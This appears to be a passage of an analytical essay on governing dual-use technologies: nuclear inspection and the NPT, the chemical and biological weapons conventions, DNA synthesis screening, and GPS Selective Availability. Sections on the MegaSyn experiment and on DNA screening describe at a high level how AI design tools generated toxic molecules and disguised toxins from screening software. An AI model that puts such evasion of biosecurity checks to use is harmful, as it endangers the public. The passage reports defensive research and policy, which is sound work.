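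The United States and the Soviet Union both studied the use of nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises other countries the benefits of such explosions at low cost. But the treaty leaves the devices themselves with the nuclear-weapon states, because a device that can excavate a harbour can also be used as a weapon.

The Americans had told India in 1970 that they would not regard any explosion using CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, and India had openly disagreed. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reviewed India's earlier statements and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." Indian officials had spoken openly of studying peaceful explosives. The promise failed because the parties had never agreed on what it forbade, and better accounting would not have settled that disagreement.

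Better accounting might still have given more warning. The same cable cites a 1972 Canadian opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified papers, describes the safeguards on CIRUS as lax. It also shows that India stopped releasing figures on plutonium production around 1970, which led Canada's prime minister to warn it against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In August 1972 American analysts put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". They then wrote less on the subject because the White House cared more about Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing.

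After the test, Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union replaced it as supplier. Moscow was careful to sell only technology under safeguards, but it valued good relations with India and did not criticise the explosion. A supplier's threat to cut off a customer has little force if the customer can buy from a rival.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had admitted to the Canadians that America's own safeguards were "lousy". In 1974 and 1975 he helped bring the main nuclear exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) explains that they were trying to close a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment but did not cover technology as such or discourage the sale of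 enrichment or reprocessing plants. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and feared seeming to join a cartel against poorer countries. It joined the group after Kissinger promised that decisions would be made by consensus, which gave the most reluctant member much influence.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1975 guidelines called for restraint in selling the most sensitive technology and listed items that buyers could have only under IAEA safeguards. George Vest, a State Department official, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. They were also voluntary. The group stopped meeting in 1978, and its members agreed on tougher controls only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's weapons programme had got. The new rules required inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, but years later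 members made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

### What inspectors count and what they miss

Nuclear inspection is a kind of auditing. A government declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample it, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. The IAEA plans this work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect a missing quantity early enough for other countries to react, so they check the most dangerous material most often. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

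Auditing works best on things that inspectors can count one by one, such as the fuel assemblies in a power station. It is harder in plants that process powders and liquids, where some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and more frequent measurements reduce the problem, but inspectors could not confirm from the accounting records alone that no plutonium was missing.

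An audit of declared material also misses whatever a government leaves out. Iraq had joined the treaty, yet it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test the environment for traces of undeclared work. Hiding a plant has since become riskier, at least in countries that accept the protocol.

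Inspectors can measure a country's nuclear material, but they cannot tell from the measurements what its government intends to do with it. They can confirm that a cylinder of uranium is where it should be, at the declared enrichment, even if the government is keeping it as the starting point for a future bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so a country can come very close to a weapon under full inspection.

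### Does civil nuclear power lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether countries with civil nuclear programmes are more likely to seek the bomb. The study covered more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann reasons that such help makes a bomb programme cheaper and leaders more confident that it will work, and concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

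*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is much more reassuring. It compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes from 1954 to 2000 and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan were among the exceptions.

Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also has two political effects that discourage this. The programme attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons programme running alongside it. It also gives the country something to lose, because reactors often depend on foreign fuel, parts and loans that could be cut off. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States got South Korea to drop the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, partly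 by threatening to withhold finance for its power reactors.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, mainly because Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which covered research and training, while Miller looks at energy programmes. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, and Israel and North Korea built bombs without any nuclear power stations. Such cases can support Fuhrmann's conclusion without counting against Miller's.

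A large relative increase in risk can also leave the outcome rare. In a made-up example, 2 of 100 countries without assistance start a weapons programme, compared with 8 of 100 countries that receive it. Assistance quadruples the risk, but 92 of the 100 countries that receive it never start a programme.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so the ambition may produce the agreement. Statistical controls can account for known threats, but not for a secret plan. Suppliers' choice of customers may matter too. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained which countries they helped.

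Only a couple of dozen countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Miller's finding is therefore good evidence against a strong link between power stations and bombs, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one.

The two agree more on policy than on statistics. Power reactors that run on imported fuel look like the safest technology to sell, and enrichment and reprocessing plants the most dangerous. But the restraining effects Miller describes depend on suppliers being willing to cut a customer off, and India found another supplier in 1974.

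### Fewer bombs than people feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. More than twenty countries without nuclear weapons generate nuclear electricity, so the benefit of the technology has spread much further than the harm.

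Inspection accounts for only part of the difference. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had an American guarantee of protection, and others did not think a bomb worth the expense. The alarm itself may also have helped, a possibility Miller raised in the title of an earlier article on such fears, "A Self-Defeating Prophecy?" It pushed the great powers to write the treaty and put pressure on their allies.

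Inspection did make it easier for willing countries to forgo the bomb. A government that would rather not build a bomb may still do so if it suspects its neighbour is building one, and credible inspections of the neighbour's plants give it one less reason to.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a party to the treaty and says its programme is peaceful. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far beyond what its power station needs. AP reported that it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to that level, which the head of the IAEA said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The accounting worked well enough to give other governments a precise figure for the stockpile, but it did not stop Iran from accumulating the uranium.

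On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the campaign. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

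Some inspections resumed at other sites in 2025. Then a new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again. By June the IAEA could no longer tell its members the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium, as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* reported. The United States and Iran reached an initial deal that month. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium. Dilution is the same approach that was called denaturing in 1946, and inspectors could confirm it only after finding the material.

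They had not done so by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covers a confidential report in which the agency said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Murphy adds that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Talks between Washington and Tehran had stalled over the uranium by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran insisted the uranium would not leave the country under any deal.

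Iran and Western governments blame each other for the loss of inspections. Speaking for Iran in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) attributed it to the American and Israeli attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied a year later that no technical obstacle now kept the inspectors out. Both can be right, since the attacks interrupted the inspections and Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors has prolonged the interruption.

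The bombing damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. But the missing stock of enriched uranium had already undergone well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so even a small surviving or hidden plant could finish the enrichment. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, but inspectors can no longer say how close it is.

### What makes inspection possible

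Bomb material is hard to produce, and fewer than twenty countries enrich uranium. A civil enrichment plant closely resembles a military one, but there are few of either, so inspectors can examine the civil ones closely.

Even so, inspection provides warning, and the value of a warning depends on how other countries respond. With South Korea, the United States used its influence as a supplier before any plant existed. With Iran, years of accurate measurement and negotiation ended in air strikes, and as a result, inspectors lost their access. The material also lasts far longer than the political agreements about it, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and a party can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

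Countries such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium under inspection for decades without building a bomb, so Lilienthal's board was too pessimistic in thinking that letting nations make their own nuclear fuel under inspection offered no security at all. But the board expected rivalry between nations to make such a system fail, however skilled the inspectors were, and in Iran rivalry did end the inspectors' count of nuclear material.

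## Chemistry and biology: two bans on harmful purposes, one inspected and one not

Nuclear inspectors benefit from the fact that bomb material is scarce and hard to make. The ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are cheaper and far more common, and factories, farms and hospitals use many of them every day. Governments that wanted to ban these weapons without giving up the science therefore had to define them by purpose. Two treaties do this in nearly the same way, but only one provides for inspectors.

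### Fritz Haber's chemistry

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and by 1913 Carl Bosch of the company BASF had turned the method into an industrial process. Factories use ammonia to make fertiliser, and by a common estimate, nearly half the people now alive depend on food grown with it. Factories also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives. When the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, the ammonia plants allowed it to keep making explosives.

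Haber's work on poison gas was separate from his work on ammonia, and it needed no new chemistry. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops under his guidance opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. The dye industry already produced chlorine in bulk, and some cities had begun to disinfect their drinking water with it. Haber later received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for synthesising ammonia.

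A ban on ammonia or chlorine would have done far more harm than good. Medicine presents the same problem. *Drugs as Chemical Weapons* finds that virtually every known group of chemical warfare agents is directly or indirectly linked to medicines, because drugs and poisons both work by changing how the body functions. Nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, became one of the first cancer drugs in the 1940s.

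Governments first tried to ban only the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed using them in war, but it did not stop countries from making, storing, testing or transferring them (Finabel, 2024). Several countries also reserved the right to ignore the ban if an enemy broke it first. Countries could therefore lawfully build up stockpiles as a deterrent, as the great powers did.

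### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* lists 193 member countries. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to run its inspections.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity. The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals fit the purpose.

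A government can say anything about its intentions, so the condition on types and quantities matters. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but if it held ten tonnes, inspectors could reject that explanation without knowing what anyone intended.

The same substance can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, apply the criterion to tear gas, which counts as a toxic chemical under the treaty. Police may use it against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

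The definition covers every toxic chemical, whatever its origin, including those nobody has invented yet. The Soviet Union secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks. The treaty's members added them to its lists of controlled chemicals only in 2019, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

### What chemical inspectors check

Inspectors could not track every toxic chemical, so the OPCW works from three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, including an ink ingredient that armies once used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. One is phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas and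 is now used to make plastics.

Companies report what they make to their governments, which report to the OPCW. Inspectors visit a selection of plants to check the figures and look for undeclared weapons chemicals. They also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that they do this because someone could make weapons by repurposing an existing chemical plant or, on a smaller scale, in a specially built laboratory.

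The treaty barely restricts chemistry itself. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, describes members' negative duty to give up chemical weapons and their positive duty to encourage peaceful chemistry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, but buying chemicals does not bring a country close to having enough of any scarce material for a bomb.

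A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection almost anywhere on the other's territory. No country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal what its spies know.

### Declared stockpiles and undeclared weapons

Members also had to destroy the weapons they owned. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the deadline as ten years after the treaty took effect, which meant 2007. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stockpiles, both missed it because old munitions are dangerous to take apart and people living near the disposal plants feared leaks. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023. The OPCW verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical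 agents in total. This was the first time an inspectorate had confirmed the destruction of all declared weapons in one category of weapons of mass destruction.

However, governments had not declared everything. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty that autumn and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries took away and destroyed under OPCW supervision. Investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and had dropped cylinders of chlorine on several towns. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's Schedules, and nobody could have confiscated all of Syria's supply because the country needed it to purify water.

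The general purpose criterion plainly bans dropping chlorine on people, so the failure was in enforcement rather than the definition. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension for the joint UN-OPCW team that had been identifying the culprits. OPCW members then gave the organisation the power to assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a light penalty for gassing civilians. Syria's rulers began to cooperate fully only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the OPCW then wanted to examine more than 100 suspected sites.

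Removing the declared stockpile was still worthwhile. Sarin is far deadlier than chlorine, and the Syrian government had much less of it afterwards. Armed groups were also overrunning parts of the country and might have captured the weapons.

Inspectors who look for stockpiles large enough to fight a war also have little chance of finding enough poison for one assassination. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement.

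### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is about twenty years older, having opened for signature in 1972 and taken effect in 1975. Members promise never to make or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. This is the same test as in the chemical treaty. For example, a country may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but may not grow them for use in a bomb.

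The biological treaty has no inspectors and no lists of facilities to inspect. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Neither country wanted to delay a treaty over inspections that seemed unworkable. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

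The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Some of them did make these products, which made the cover more convincing. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who also worked on the tear gas guidelines, at first found that explanation plausible. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team that interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

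Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. It is unclear whether inspectors would have discovered as much. British and American experts toured several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that seemed out of proportion to the stated work, but their hosts offered a peaceful explanation. Further visits by the three countries broke down within a few years. Still, the visitors had seen enough to keep asking questions, and inspectors under a treaty might have asked those questions a decade earlier.

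In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare important sites and admit visitors. By 2001 the draft was about 200 pages long. On 25 July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. The negotiations collapsed. Other countries also had objections, but they did not have to press them once the United States had refused.

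Six weeks later, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called the project defensive, and it may well have been, but the United States had not declared it. The treaty still has no inspectors, and even an inspector would have had trouble telling this project from an offensive one.

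### Why one industry accepted inspection

American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections they would later undergo. They took part in trial inspections during the negotiations and then lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and protect their foreign sales. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the industry estimated that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The American drug industry, by contrast, opposed routine visits under the biological protocol.

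Part of the difference is technical. A chemical arsenal for use in war weighs many tonnes, and a country has to get the ingredients from somewhere. Microbes, however, multiply. A bacterium that divided every half hour and never ran short of food would have $2^{48}$ descendants after a day, or about 280 trillion. A small sample can therefore matter as much as a large stock, so biology has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors' "significant quantity". Peaceful and military uses are also hard to tell apart, since a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon.

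Inspections also put trade secrets at greater risk in biology than in chemistry. A drug company's most valuable property may be a microbial strain or the exact conditions for growing it, and a visitor could carry out a sample of the strain in a pocket. Chemical inspectors can use instruments that identify only listed chemicals, so a company's recipes stay private. A useful test of a biological sample is likely to reveal much more.

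False alarms are a further problem where illegal work resembles legal work. Suppose inspectors visit 5,000 biological sites, four of which are making weapons. If they become suspicious at half of the guilty sites and 1% of the innocent ones, they will report two true alarms and about 50 false ones. Each false alarm could damage an honest company's reputation, and a guilty country could cite them to protest that inspectors suspect everyone. The problem is milder with chemicals, because a nerve agent in a pesticide plant has few innocent explanations.

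None of this made inspection impossible. Drug companies already admit government inspectors, who examine their production methods closely before approving a medicine for sale. But those inspectors usually work for a regulator the company knows, while international inspectors may come from countries with competing firms. Supporters of the protocol, including Britain, also argued that visits would be useful even if they didn't prove guilt, because a cheating government would have to hide its work better, which would mean spending more and involving more people who might talk.

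How often each kind of weapon has been used doesn't show how much inspection matters. Armies have used chemical weapons in several wars since 1975, and biological weapons in few if any. They have probably avoided biological weapons more because these are slow and unpredictable, and the disease may spread back to the attacker, than because of the treaty. Despite these drawbacks, the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and hid its programme for nearly twenty years.

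### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Both treaties mainly bind governments and date from a time when designing a new poison or microbe took skilled people years of work. AI may change who can do it. Since 2014 Switzerland has hosted the Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the two treaties. In 2021 the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how someone might misuse its drug-discovery software.

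The company answered with the MegaSyn experiment, in which it reversed the program's goal and got about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the list included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules. Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, found it "a little surreal" that the work was so much like the company's ordinary search for medicines.

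The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the program, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody made or tested any of them. Finding VX suggests that the program was searching in the right area, but doesn't confirm its predictions about molecules nobody has studied.

It also did not show that such a list would help an attacker very much. Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons of mass destruction at Georgia Tech, explains in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that a novel chemical is harder to make and handle safely than a known one. She thinks AI design tools might help an extremely motivated group, such as a sophisticated state programme.

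Less capable groups already know of more poisons than they can make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, trained chemists and its own chemical plant, but the sarin it made was impure. When the cult released it on crowded Tokyo subway trains in 1995, it killed 13 people, though it injured many more.

The general purpose criterion already covers all 40,000 molecules, since anyone who made one as a weapon would break the ban. Inspectors are less well prepared, because new molecules would not be on the Schedules and an instrument that identifies only listed chemicals could miss them.

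### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer can't do any harm until it is made into a physical molecule. Laboratories usually order custom DNA online from companies that synthesise it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, therefore call synthesis a choke point. Checking DNA orders works whichever AI model produced the design, whereas removing biological data from AI training affects only the models whose developers do it.

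*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers usually screen orders. They compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and review it further if there is a close match. They also verify the customer's identity and consider whether the stated research makes sense. The comparison can detect a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one in the databases.

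AI tools for designing proteins can weaken that resemblance by altering the sequence that encodes a protein while keeping its shape and perhaps its function. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that screening software often missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the experiment as a computer simulation in which most of the redesigned toxins might have passed screening.

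The researchers then borrowed a practice from cybersecurity by telling the industry's International Gene Synthesis Consortium and government biosecurity experts before they told the public (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). A wider team spent ten months on a patch, which went to DNA suppliers around the world. The patched tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. Wittmann and colleagues published the findings in October 2025.

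Giving defenders a head start worked here, on a small scale. The researchers could delay publication until the patch was ready, and the defenders were a fairly small group of companies that could install it quickly. Someone else could have found the flaw in the meantime, but there is no public sign that anyone exploited it.

The simulation also did not show that the redesigned toxins would work. A later laboratory study of harmless proteins suggests that the design tools it tested may be unable to disguise a protein from the patched software while keeping it working. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and add a harder test of four patched screening tools. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins, nearly all redesigned versions of dangerous ones, into about 700,000 short pieces and checked which pieces the tools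 flagged.

Two of the tools worked well on pieces down to about 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. A third missed many dangerous sequences and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. False alarms also matter, because every flagged order from an honest laboratory takes up somebody's time.

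Several of Wittmann's co-authors work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA, so they have an interest in good results. But they expect the current method to become less effective as AI design improves, and to fail if AI can design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. Suppliers would then need software that predicts what a sequence does, and the early versions that exist are not ready for use.

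### The rules in 2026

American suppliers screened orders voluntarily for many years. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that met its screening standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that this requirement was due to start in April 2025, with stricter standards from October 2026, but that in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days.

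The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers to federally funded scientists will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and report flagged orders. New benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, will have to refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

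Under the previous rules, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screeners, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. A researcher who buys from a supplier not on the list risks losing federal funding for up to five years.

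The policy does not cover privately funded work, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections from scientists who mostly welcome the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about pieces of DNA too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply to new machines, and that manufacturers need not replace the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

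Even widespread screening would leave gaps. Sentinel Bio, which funds screening efforts, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random will stop it 72% of the time. A buyer who tries three suppliers at random then has about a 63% chance of getting the order filled.

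But there is also a 98% chance that at least one supplier flags the same buyer's order. Refusal alone is weak protection against a persistent buyer, so much depends on whether the supplier reports the attempt and whether anyone acts on the report. The new policy sends flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. The calculation assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers screen, so Joshua and colleagues want to keep that uncertain.

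Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want a wider law, because screening costs money and a company that skips it can charge less. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, much as chemical manufacturers once supported a treaty that would bind their competitors. Bipartisan bills are before the House and the Senate, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in its next term.

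Other countries have gone less far. Britain published guidance in October 2024 for all users and suppliers, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes. An international technical standard also dates from 2024, but no country has to adopt it, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

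Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges members to take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on their territory from making or acquiring biological weapons. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that these measures may already include requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, now that free automated screening exists. The convention has no inspectorate to enforce that reading, so each government decides for itself which measures are necessary.

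Screening may also become less useful. Joshua and colleagues report that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genes from short pieces, and that AI agents may get past many current checks unless suppliers improve them. They are working on both problems but say they would give screening a lower priority if technology overtook it. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

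## A weaker version for the public: satellite navigation and encryption

Governments have tried letting everyone use a technology while keeping the best version for themselves, much as AI developers now sell models with stronger or weaker safeguards to different customers. In the 1990s, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal from its navigation satellites inaccurate, and it let companies freely export encryption software only if the encryption was weak enough to break.

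### The error in the civilian signal

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and it needs four satellites to work out where it is. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second causes an error of about 30 metres in the distance.

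The military used this sensitivity to degrade the civilian signal, a policy it called Selective Availability. According to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing note, the satellites altered their clock signals and orbital data in a coded way that authorised receivers could undo. The error kept changing, so civilians could not quickly average it out. Civilian receivers were expected to give a horizontal position within 100 metres of the true one 95% of the time. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the specified figure for military receivers as 21 metres.

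The policy began on 25 March 1990, and the military suspended it within six months. American forces had too few military receivers for the Gulf War, so they bought more than 10,000 civilian ones and set the error to zero. Because the setting was global, Iraq could have used the more accurate signal too. The military restored the error on 1 July 1991.

### How differential correction removed the error

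Civilians who needed better accuracy could get it from differential correction. This uses a reference station whose exact location surveyors have measured, so it can calculate its true distance from each satellite. Suppose a satellite is 22,000,000 metres away, but the station measures 22,000,030 from its signal. The station broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres, and nearby receivers subtract 30 metres from their own measurements of the distance to that satellite. The method doesn't require breaking the military code, and it works equally well whether the atmosphere or the Air Force caused the error, provided the station updates its corrections often enough and the receiver is not too far away.

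The US government built some of these stations itself. The Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, set up a network to help ships enter harbours and declared it fully operational in *Differential Global Positioning System (DGPS)* (1999). The Federal Aviation Administration was developing a similar system for aircraft. These agencies were therefore paying to remove an error that another part of the government was adding. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), a transportation official put his department's spending on such systems at $100–120 million that year. Not all of that spending was due to Selective Availability, since aircraft would have needed more precision and prompt warnings of faulty signals even without it.

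The Pentagon knew about differential correction but thought enemies would prefer the plain civilian signal, which was easier to use. It also expected it could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's committee disagreed, arguing that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station, which was cheap, hard to detect, and took less than an hour to install. Commercial services already offered accuracy of about one metre in most populated parts of the world, and Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error. The committee wanted the United States to turn Selective Availability off immediately and rely on jamming in war zones.

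Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, a study for the White House by the research organisation RAND, were more cautious. They found that the error could protect small, hardened targets from cruise missiles with ordinary warheads, if the attacker had no differential correction. It did little to protect large targets such as ports and airfields, and almost nothing against chemical or biological warheads, which don't need to land precisely. They advised keeping the option until the military had shown it could block the signal in other ways. They also thought the error might have encouraged people to adopt differential services, which corrected it.

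### Why the error ended in 2000

President Clinton promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability within ten years, and he ended it in 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that this would best serve transport safety, science and commerce, and that, according to threat assessments, it would have minimal impact on national security. By then people were using more than four million GPS receivers, and the market was worth over $8 billion a year.

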